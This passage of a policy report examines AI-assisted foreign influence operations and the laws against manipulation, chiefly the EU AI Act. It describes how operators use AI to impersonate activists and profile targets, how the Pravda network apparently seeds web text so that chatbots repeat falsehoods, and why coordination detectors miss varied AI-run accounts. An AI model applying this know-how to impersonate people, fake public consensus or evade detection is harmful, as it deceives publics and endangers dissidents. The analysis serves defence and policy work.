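The Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues matched survey answers from 1,496 American users with the posts that appeared in their feeds. They estimated that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts in the eight months before the 2016 US election.

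Most of those people saw very few of the posts. In the sample, 1% of users (about 15 people) accounted for 70% of exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who needed the least persuading to vote for Donald Trump, saw about nine times as many of the agency's posts as Democrats or independents did.

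Eady and colleagues surveyed the same people before and at the end of the campaign. People who had seen more of the posts did not change their views on policy any differently from the rest, and they were no more likely to switch to Trump, vote for a third party or stay at home. The estimated effect on Trump's vote was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

This makes a large effect very unlikely but does not rule out a small one. Eady and colleagues compare their estimate with Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they call his narrowest, but he won Michigan by only about 0.2 points. Hillary Clinton would have needed more states than Michigan to win the election. The study was also observational, covered only Twitter, and could not measure the indirect effects of the public's reaction to the Russian campaign. Years of argument about whether Russia had swung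 the election may have harmed trust in elections more than the posts did.

### What AI does for an operation

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. OpenAI publishes similar accounts for ChatGPT. Both companies rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far content spreads. In Category One, content stays in one community on one platform. An operation enters Category Four when mainstream media carry its content. A high rating does not show that anyone believed the content.

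| Who ran it | What AI produced | Where the content went | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Kenyan marketer | Batches of 50 posts written to look spontaneous | Fake accounts on X | One |
| A French advertising agency, for unknown clients | Thousands of articles in about 20 languages | About 70 fake news sites and matching X accounts | Two |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Manuals, campaign plans, personas and posts | Several platforms, including channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards | Three |
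| A pro-Russian operator writing about Africa | Articles, many under the name of an academic who seems not to exist | African news websites | Four (low end) |
| A Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | A local FM radio station, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |

The two operations in Category Four reached that level through outlets that already had an audience. Anthropic also found that content reached the most real people when state media distributed it, while most of the other material drew little or no real engagement.

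OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that comes close to a test of what determines a post's reach. Someone linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six of them later appeared on different X accounts. One post got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the posts.

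AI mainly saved the operators labour. The Iranian bodies used Claude to write doctrine manuals and lists of targets, and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. They worked in six languages and planned to expand to 20. Anthropic thinks this would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. There is little sign that these operators modelled what particular people believed. They adapted material to different languages and invented personas, as propagandists did before AI. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) similarly concludes that AI improved Iran's influence work without fundamentally changing the doctrine behind it.

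Russian state media used Claude to prepare news articles. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles, which Sputnik's Telegram channel and the news agency RIA Novosti published. Other outlets then repeated the stories, which made a single claim seem to be confirmed by several independent sources. One post that Anthropic could match exactly had about 2,000 views.

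### Operations that profiled their audience

The clearest attempt to model individual people was an operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They also had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by an activist, then hold live political conversations with the activist's contacts under the activist's name. They built psychological profiles of dozens of people from about 52,000 archived messages.

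The operators seem to have used planning theory of mind, since they inferred what particular people thought and then tried to influence them in conversation. It is unknown whether this worked. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two and could not tell how much genuine engagement it drew. But such an operation may harm a group without changing anyone's opinion. Dissidents in a police state have to trust that messages come from the named sender, and a few impersonations could make that trust hard to sustain.

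An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a platform that sorted Malaysian voters in all 222 constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty, and it ran about 1,000 fake accounts. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official, but that figure is nearly worthless as a measure of influence because the platform also sold artificial views. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic found no sign that the content had spread to real communities.

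The best-known case of profiling is GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson obtained its internal documents. Defense One (2025) reports that an institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, and that the company has worked with Chinese intelligence, party and military bodies, though nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. According to The Record, GoLaxy collects millions of data points from social platforms, builds psychological profiles from them, and generates text to suit each profile. Goldstein and Benson wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that it had profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress, over 2,000 other American public figures and more than 5,000 Taiwanese accounts. Its active campaigns seemed confined to the Indo-Pacific.

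GoLaxy denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). Goldstein and Benson have since published them in *The GoLaxy Documents*. Even if they are genuine, they may exaggerate what the company's product can do, and a file on a politician doesn't show that anyone used it. No one has measured an effect on the people profiled. Since personal profiles added little in the large persuasion experiments, such files may be most useful for choosing whom to approach.

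### Changing what people talk about

The best measurement of an operation's effect on a whole public measures attention rather than belief. Since 2023, a Russian network that researchers call Storm-1516 has spread invented stories in the West. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) links the network to Russian military intelligence and reports that it is thought to include people from the "troll factory" behind the 2016 campaign. US Vice President JD Vance has repeated one of its stories. According to NewsGuard, the network fabricates its claims with AI personas and forged documents, publishes them on fake news sites, and spreads them through bots and pro-Kremlin influencers.

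In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University explained how they had measured the results. They followed 11 false stories about the supposed corruption of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. In one, his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Nobody could repeat that story without mentioning Cartier and Zelenskyy together, which hardly anyone had done before, so the researchers could count posts on X that contained both words before and after it appeared. On average, a story made up about 8% of all conversation about Zelenskyy in the week after its release.

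That is a large share, but counting words doesn't show whether people believed a story, mocked it or rebutted it. The 11 stories were also well documented, so they may have been among the network's more successful ones. And the result doesn't isolate AI's contribution, since human influencers did much of the spreading.

Linvill argues that changing a conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may take what people are discussing for what people believe. This would manipulate second-order beliefs, and it would work even if no ordinary reader believed the story. The study did not survey any policymakers, so it is still a hypothesis that they make this mistake. But a false story does take attention away from other subjects. If one in twelve posts about the town's mayor concerned an invented bribe, the mayor would have to spend time denying it, and the town would have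 less time for the street.

### Reaching people through their chatbots

Some operations seem to target AI systems instead of people. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies the same articles across hundreds of web domains. Schroeder and colleagues, in their warning about swarms, note that its sites are awkward to read and have few human visitors. They infer that the articles are meant for the programs that collect training text for language models. If a model learns a false story this way, it could repeat the story to people who have never heard of the network.

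The inference about the network's purpose is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the tactic works. Testing that would require comparing models trained with and without the network's articles, which only a developer can easily do. Models are also trained on an enormous amount of other text, so the articles may have little effect except on obscure topics, where there is little else to learn from.

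A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a falsehood without retraining. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Less than two weeks later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reported that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated claims from the video, which it linked to Russia. The tools presumably found the claims through live search, since developers don't retrain models that fast. Only days before the video appeared, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) had reported concern about this tactic.

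A voter who doubts a video might well ask a chatbot whether it is true. If the chatbot repeats the video's claim, the voter may think that two sources agree when there is only one. This is more worrying than fake accounts because the people running the operation don't need followers. It is also easier to fix, since a few companies can correct their chatbots' answers for everyone.

### Better production, unproven persuasion

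Generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether these campaigns influence public opinion remains an open question (DiResta, 2026, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*). The evidence on production is now strong. Single operators have used AI to do the work of teams, in languages they may not speak. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility among readers.

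The same paper finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and it predicts that mixed teams of people and AI will come first. It examines Mali and Ethiopia as places where such operations could do particular damage because armed conflict and distrust already distort public debate, but it does not document an AI-run campaign in either country.

Only about 36% of people in the UN telecoms agency's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio is still the most common source of news in the countries surveyed. This limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. But those online include many of the journalists, officials and politicians who set the national agenda. They might mistake a false online consensus for public opinion and repeat it on the radio to people who never saw the fake accounts.

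The lack of evidence that AI-assisted operations have changed opinions is only weak evidence that they haven't, partly because developers can describe only the operations they catch, and careless operators are easier to catch. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead without its models only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit a progress report. According to the user's reports, the wider effort involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models running on local machines, which no American developer can monitor.

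Another reason is that small effects are very hard to measure. Suppose researchers could randomly expose one group of voters to a campaign and keep another group away from it. If support for a policy starts near 50%, then for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change, each group would need about

7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000 people.

(The 7.84 comes from the usual standards for statistical significance and power, and the 0.5 reflects how much yes-or-no answers vary.) Using earlier answers from the same people would reduce this number, but the 2016 study had fewer than 1,500 participants and no random assignment. Researchers who study a real campaign usually can't even find out who saw it.

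When a campaign posts in public, low view counts are direct evidence that it failed. The videos OpenAI found attacking Takaichi, for example, had single-digit views. A lack of evidence is a bigger problem for private conversations, paid influencers and chatbots' answers, where outsiders can see neither the audience nor the effect.

### Finding accounts that act together

Platforms mostly look for coordination, because accounts under one operator's control behave more alike than independent people do. Suppose two unrelated accounts share the same link within the same minute about once in every 1,000 posts. There are 15,504 ways to choose five posts out of 20, so the chance that the two accounts coincide five times in 20 posts is about

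15,504 × 0.001⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹,

or one in 65 billion. A platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so roughly eight pairs would coincide this often by luck. If a detector finds hundreds, nearly all of them must have something in common.

Bots that copy and paste are easy to catch by looking for accounts whose posts coincide. AI-controlled accounts can each have their own vocabulary, interests and hours, so two of them may coincide only twice in 20 posts. About 94 million pairs of unrelated accounts would coincide that often by chance, so this method could not tell the fake accounts from the unrelated ones.

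Operations that vary their text can still leave other clues. The French agency's network adapted its articles to different regional audiences, but on one day its sites published almost identical stories about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The agency had also registered the domains within a ten-week period, put the sites on shared infrastructure, and created most of the supporting accounts in the same two months. Schroeder and colleagues expect such clues to become rarer as operators learn from their mistakes. They propose continuous monitoring with public audits to make attacks more expensive, since no detector will stop them all.

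A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes honest accounts act independently, but real supporters of a cause coordinate too. Suppose 300 residents who want the street closed belong to a mailing list and share whatever link the organiser sends as soon as it arrives. If any two of them coincide in a tenth of their posts, about 4% of pairs will coincide at least five times in 20 posts. The detector would therefore flag about 1,900 pairs of real neighbours as suspicious.

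Exposing an influence operation can hurt a genuine movement, even when the finding is correct. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. The campaign stayed in Category One and, as OpenAI acknowledges, exploited concerns Americans already had. But OpenAI depends on data centres, and opponents of a new one may now have to prove that they aren't Chinese bots. Anyone who publishes such a finding should therefore also say how small a share of the debate is fake.

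### Warnings, proof of personhood and shared reports

Schroeder and colleagues also propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts that probably come from a swarm, explain why, and let users hide them. The labels would sometimes be wrong. If a forum has 1,000 residents and 100 fake accounts, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 5% of the residents, it will label 90 fakes and 50 real people, so more than a third of its labels will be wrong. Operators could make this worse by reporting their opponents as fake. The Chinese operators whom OpenAI described already file abusive reports against dissidents' accounts.

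If users proved that they were people, platforms wouldn't have to guess from their behaviour. Schroeder and colleagues consider this one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but they don't want platforms to demand real names. They prefer systems that would let a user prove she is a person without revealing her identity, and that would repeat the check periodically in case someone had taken over her account. Small subscription fees would also discourage anyone from running thousands of accounts.

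Identity checks would burden some people more than others. Millions of people online have no identity documents, and biometric checks create their own privacy risks. Dissidents and whistleblowers often depend on anonymity for their safety, and a leak from the verification system could expose them. This danger is real, since Anthropic found Chinese and Iranian state bodies using Claude to monitor and profile dissidents. Less is at stake on a residents' forum, so it could probably use a stricter check than a national platform.

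Proof of personhood would also have missed some of the most successful operations. The influencers who spread Storm-1516's stories are real people, and so are the staff of the radio station in the Central African Republic. Proof of personhood works best against false consensus, where fake accounts make a view seem more widely held than it is, but does little against propaganda that real people repeat for money or because they believe it.

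The riskiest proposal is to have AI agents answer a campaign with openly labelled counter-messages. Schroeder and colleagues accept that a government could use such agents to suppress dissent, and would allow them only under independent oversight and only after someone had verified the manipulation. A less risky proposal is to deny advertising revenue to swarm content and disrupt the firms that sell influence. The French and Turkish companies that Anthropic exposed were both such firms.

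No single organisation sees a whole operation. An AI developer sees the planning, a platform sees the posts, and local journalists may know who is paying. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would set common standards of evidence and publish verified incident reports. Organisations already share information informally, with some success. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, and the Central African one after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation that had funded the radio station.

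Public institutions that study foreign influence operations are fragile. DiResta (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that the United States dismantled much of its capacity for this research, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center, before X's removal of a network of Chinese bots revived interest in the subject. A senior official had accused the centre of censorship by proxy during the 2020 election. DiResta, who helped run the research partnership alleged to be the proxy, rejects the charge. An observatory would probably face similar accusations whenever its findings embarrassed one political side, so it would need to publish enough evidence for that side's experts to check them.

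## Laws against manipulation that harms groups

Identity checks, swarm labels and shared incident reports depend mostly on what platforms and developers are willing to do. The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI. The ban mentions harm to a "group of persons", but it would probably not cover a chatbot that slants its answers or a swarm that fakes agreement. Other European rules require companies to look for risks to society as a whole. These rules fit collective harm better than the ban does, but they require less of companies.

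### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act now prohibits nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, including the two on manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) makes manipulation illegal only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
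3. The techniques materially distort the behaviour of a person or a group, or aim to.
4. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each condition. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

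The first condition applies to both the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. It applies even if they are outside the EU, as long as people in the EU receive the system's output. Publishing a system under an open-source licence is no defence. Suppliers must take feasible steps against misuse they could reasonably foresee, so a developer whose model was used to run a swarm might share responsibility with the swarm's operator.

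The Act doesn't define subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to the Commission, subliminal techniques are ones that people don't consciously notice, such as an image flashed too briefly to register. Manipulative techniques undermine free choice, for example by tailoring messages to a person's weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission's interpretation is close to this report's definition of manipulation, and both exclude persuasion that is open about its aims and gives people accurate information they can evaluate.

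A system that learned manipulative behaviour from its training data can break the law even if nobody intended the manipulation, so an accidental political lean could in principle count. But the Commission would excuse incidental manipulation if the supplier had taken appropriate precautions. It takes a similar view of ordinary factual errors, unless the system is used in a sensitive context such as elections.

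For the third condition, the Commission borrows a test from consumer law. A regulator asks how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, or can look at particular people if the manipulation is highly personalised. In consumer law this is a matter of judgement and doesn't require proof that a certain percentage of people changed their behaviour. The distortion only has to be likely. The Court of Justice has also held in a consumer case that accurate information can mislead through its presentation. True claims may therefore not protect a chatbot that misleads with carefully selected facts.

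The fourth condition sets a high standard for an informed decision. People should understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. Few chatbot users understand how the system might affect them. The Commission includes interference with how people form opinions, but the Act still requires a decision. If a resident of the town changes her mind about closing the main street and then neither votes nor speaks, it is hard to say which decision the manipulation caused.

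### Harm to a person and harm to a group

Lawmakers deliberately included groups in Article 5(1)(a). The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only harm to individuals, but the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023 added groups to both those whose behaviour a system distorts and those it harms. A system could therefore break the law by manipulating some people in a way that hurts others, such as residents who never opened the forum.

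The difficulty is the word "significant", which the Act does not define. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and accepts that broader harm to society may accompany these. It tells regulators to consider how many people a practice affects, as well as its indirect and systemic effects. But it also says that "individual effects should be always material and significant in each case".

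That sentence matters a great deal when a harm is spread thinly. The total harm is

number of people × average harm to each.

A chatbot that cheats 100 people out of €2,000 each causes €200,000 of damage, and each victim has clearly suffered significant harm. Suppose another chatbot manipulates voters into supporting a policy that costs 10 million people €20 each. The total is €200 million, a thousand times as much, but no one has lost enough to meet the Commission's wording.

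Harm to a group's shared facts or independent judgement is even harder to bring under the bans, because there may be no individual losses to add up. The Commission says the bans are meant to protect individual autonomy and well-being, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets them the same way. On that view, harm to society can make an individual harm worse, but it is doubtful that the bans cover harm to society when no individual is harmed.

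A broader reading seems to fit the text of the Act better. The Act refers to significant harm to a "group of persons", and a town that can no longer find out what its residents want has arguably suffered such harm even if no resident has. The Act also lists protecting democracy among its aims. However, the Commission says in its guidelines that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines, so a regulator who followed the guidelines would probably not bring such a case.

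Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It does not require proof of an impaired decision, since these people may be less able to protect themselves. Loneliness does not qualify, because anyone can be lonely. The ban mentions only harm to persons, but the Commission counts harm to groups here too. One of its examples is a chatbot that targets vulnerable groups with misinformation or hate speech, which leads to polarisation and possibly to injuries and deaths. This is the guidelines' clearest example of harm to a society, but it still relies on physical harm to individuals.

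### The test applied to a chatbot and a swarm

Suppose the company behind the town's most popular chatbot secretly instructs it to argue against closing the main street whenever a resident asks about traffic. The chatbot says only true things, but it gives only the arguments against the closure. Or suppose an operator fills the residents' forum with 300 AI-controlled accounts that pose as neighbours and oppose the closure.

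| Condition | Chatbot with a hidden slant | Swarm that fakes agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI system on the market or in use | Met | Met |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably met, since the owner hides the aim | Met, since the accounts pose as residents |
| Materially distorted behaviour | Doubtful, since most people act as they would have anyway | Arguable, since some supporters fall silent |
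| Impaired decision | Hard to show for an average user | Plausible, since residents misjudge what their neighbours think |
| Significant harm | Probably not met if each person must suffer it | Probably not met, unless the accounts also harass people or incite violence |

The company's secret instruction would be good evidence of its objective, and the regulator can meet the third condition by proving the objective, without proving the effect. But the regulator would still need to show that the instruction was reasonably likely to change decisions and cause someone significant harm.

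The research would not help the regulator much. Even if the one-point effect of covert argument in the eight-week field experiment was real, it would change only about ten of the town's 1,000 votes. That could decide a local question, but an average resident would have voted the same way without the chatbot. The company could also announce that its chatbot opposes the closure. If the arguments were accurate, this would probably be lawful persuasion, although the residents' judgements would be no more independent than before.

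The swarm is easier to call deceptive. The Commission gives the use of AI to impersonate people as an example of a system whose objective is to deceive. What the regulator would struggle to prove is what would have happened otherwise. Suppose 60 supporters would have spoken at a council meeting, but only 45 do because the forum has convinced the others that they are alone. Fifteen people have been silenced, out of 955 who said nothing. The chance that any particular silent resident would have spoken is

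15 / 955 ≈ 1.6%.

A court that examined residents one at a time would conclude in each case that the swarm had probably made no difference. The regulator does not have to identify the 15 residents, because it only has to show a likely effect on the group. If it knew to expect 60 speakers, it could also show that 45 or fewer would speak by chance only about 3% of the time, provided people decide independently. But nobody knows how many would have spoken without the swarm, and the harm to each of the 15 is still small.

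The law is much more likely to cover a swarm that harasses one councillor out of public life than one that quietly misleads the whole town. The Commission cites AI-driven harassment as a cause of psychological distress, insomnia and worse physical health, and it considers systems that incite people to violent crime harmful enough to fall under the ban.

### Rules for risks to society

A second part of the AI Act can apply without an individual victim. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include harm to "society as a whole" that can spread at scale. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter must always consider four risks: harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and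 nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; and cyberattacks.

The code's definition of harmful manipulation comes much closer to covering collective harm than Article 5 does. It covers the use of persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. It therefore includes changes in belief that lead to no decision. It could also cover an operator who misleads only a few officials about what the public wants.

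The code, however, deals mainly with what a model makes possible, and each signatory judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It would help little against an owner who slants a chatbot on purpose, because the owner would be assessing itself. The duties also don't cover some smaller models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, but in the persuasion experiments a small open model with special training was as persuasive as a much larger one. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI, which makes Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must comply with the law in some other way.

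On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on model developers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that it can fine a developer solely for refusing a request for information.

On the same day, an amendment to the AI Act changed who enforces its rules for finished products. National authorities had been responsible for the bans in Article 5. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own model, and for AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. It can inspect offices, accept binding promises and impose fines. A company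 that slanted its own chatbot would probably answer to the AI Office. Someone who built a swarm on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority, so a campaign that used both methods might need two investigations.

The Act's transparency rules address deception more directly. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, and users of AI must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that since 2 December 2026, companies whose AI generators were on sale before August must also add machine-readable marks to the output. These rules could apply to a swarm without proof of harm, but an operator who is already hiding is unlikely to follow them. Labelling text as AI-written also does not reveal whose interests the AI serves.

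### Platforms and political advertising

Swarms operate mostly on social media, where the Digital Services Act applies. At least once a year, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess whether their services could harm civic discourse or elections, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. The assessments must cover the platforms' recommendation systems and any deliberate manipulation of their services, including through fake accounts and automation. Independent auditors check whether the platforms comply.

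These duties fit false consensus well because they concern the effect on public debate, so nobody has to show which users changed their minds. But a platform can meet its duty by taking reasonable precautions, even if a swarm on it succeeds. The town's own forum would be far too small to qualify. The duties cover covert steering by a chatbot only if the chatbot is part of a designated platform or search engine, as Grok is on X.

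The Commission has used the Digital Services Act in related cases. It began investigating TikTok in December 2024, after a Romanian court annulled the first round of a presidential election amid allegations of a coordinated online campaign. A year later it fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy a "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check. The badge misled users about which accounts were authentic, and the Commission did not have to prove that this had changed anyone's opinion.

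The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry a label that identifies them as political and names who paid. According to the Commission, advertisers may target people online only with personal data that those people provided and explicitly agreed to share for this purpose. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions or religion. The regulation covers messages designed to influence local decisions as well as national elections, so a paid campaign about the town's street could fall under it.

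It could also apply to the slanted chatbot. Its definition of political advertising includes messages that an organisation produces in-house to influence a vote or a law. A regulator could argue that the company was running an unlabelled campaign, and would not need to show that the campaign worked. But it is untested whether a chatbot's answer to a user's question counts as an advertisement, and personal opinions are exempt.

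| Rule | What a regulator has to show | Largest fine for a company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, systemic risk | A developer failed to assess or reduce a risk to society | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
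| Digital Services Act | A very large platform failed to assess or reduce risks to public debate or elections | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Political advertising regulation | An advertiser or publisher broke the rules on labels or targeting | 6% of annual income, budget or turnover |

The rule with the highest fine is the hardest to apply to collective harm. The other rules are easier to enforce, but most of them penalize poor precautions or missing information, so the town might still have lost its vote even with full compliance.

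### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have announced a case under either ban on manipulation, almost two years after they took effect. This is weak evidence that companies are obeying them, because fines only became available in August 2025 and covert manipulation is hard to notice. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to a regulator, even if they haven't been harmed, which could help when each victim has too little at stake to sue.

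The first test of the Commission's new powers does not involve persuasion. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their AI systems gained access to outside organisations' computers. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree on whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December.

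Resources may limit enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and manipulation will probably compete with more visible dangers for their time. A hacked company can report the break-in and point to the damage, but to find a political slant that moves opinion by one point, somebody would have to ask a chatbot the same questions for months, with no complaint to start from.

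### China and the United States

China regulates effects on public opinion more directly. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid companies from using algorithms to register fake accounts, generate fake likes, comments and shares, or manipulate rankings to influence opinion online. A company that ran the town's swarm would break these rules even if no one could prove that it had harmed a resident.

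The December 2025 draft of China's rules for human-like AI services covers individual psychology in more detail. It would forbid providers to push users into unreasonable decisions through algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps". Providers could not make psychological control or addiction of users a design goal, and would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Services with at least a million registered users would need a security assessment. The draft's provisions on emotional dependence overlap with Article 5 but require less proof of harm.

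The Chinese approach would cover more collective manipulation by companies, but it does little to preserve the public's independent judgement. The algorithm rules also require providers to uphold "mainstream values", which the state defines. The government can therefore use these companies to steer the whole public in one direction, while forbidding them to do so for their own purposes.

In the United States, no federal law prohibits AI manipulation as such. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but its powers concern commerce, and a hidden political slant may not mislead anyone about a purchase. The First Amendment protects most political speech, including much that is false. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content on First Amendment grounds.

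Rules about false identity have a better chance than rules about false content. Since 2019, California has banned passing bots off as human in order to influence how people vote in an election. The ban fits a political swarm quite well and doesn't require proof that the swarm influenced anyone. It would not cover the forum posts if the council were deciding the matter itself, because there would be no election. It would not cover the slanted chatbot either, because its users know it is a machine.

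### Objections

One complaint about Article 5 is that nobody can tell in advance what it forbids. The Act leaves its central terms undefined, and the Commission repeatedly says that what counts as a violation depends on the case. A company might drop harmless features to be safe, and a manipulator could dispute what the terms mean. Defenders can reply that European consumer law has used similarly broad standards since 2005, and that courts have made them workable case by case. That reply is fair for sales tactics, where there have been many cases, but less convincing for political influence, which the guidelines barely discuss. The first company taken to court over political influence would have little guidance to rely on.

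Making the law more precise would not necessarily help groups. A rule that only serious individual harm counts would settle most of the uncertainty, but it would permanently exclude the silenced town. Legislators could instead state that damage to an election or a public consultation counts as significant harm to a group. They would then have to say how much damage is enough, which has been the hardest question to answer with the persuasion experiments.

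Freedom of expression is a harder problem. Campaigners, newspapers and charities all try to change what the public thinks, and many give only one side. A regulator with the power to punish "distorted" opinion could use it against unpopular views. The exemption for lawful persuasion and the narrow reading of Article 5 protect against this, so the gap in the ban is partly deliberate. The Digital Services Act has no comparable threshold of harm, and a platform that fears a fine might remove lawful arguments along with the fake accounts.

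Strict rules can also reduce honest debate. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in 2025 because they considered the new regulation unworkable. That removed some targeted propaganda, but small parties and local campaigns lost a cheap way to reach voters. Rules against secrecy, such as a duty to disclose who instructs a chatbot or controls an account, are probably the safest for free expression. Under such rules, residents could still make any argument for or against closing the street, and their neighbours would know who was speaking.

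Governments may be the most dangerous manipulators, and the AI Act restrains them only in part. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended text keeps this exclusion. A state could describe a covert campaign among its own citizens as a defence against foreign propaganda. Each country also decides how far regulators can fine its public bodies.

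The exclusion does not cover a system that also serves another purpose, and the Court of Justice has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The court has also ruled that road safety is not a matter of national security, so a transport ministry that used a chatbot to manipulate the town over its main street could not rely on the exclusion. But these limits help only if someone finds out about the campaign, and a security service has the means and the legal right to keep much of its work secret.

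The AI Office, which enforces the rules, also has political interests. It is part of the Commission, which proposes EU laws and has a stake in how people see them. If the Office investigated a chatbot for turning users against a Commission proposal, the company behind the chatbot could plausibly call this censorship. Courts can review the Commission's decisions, but only after they are made. Independent researchers with access to the chatbot's answers would be a better check, because they could test whether it also slants answers in the Commission's favour.

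## How AI developers test for and restrict manipulation

The EU's code of practice asks developers to consider harmful manipulation, but lets them decide how much is acceptable. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of dangers that could delay a model's release, while Google added manipulation to its own list five months later.

### Google's threshold

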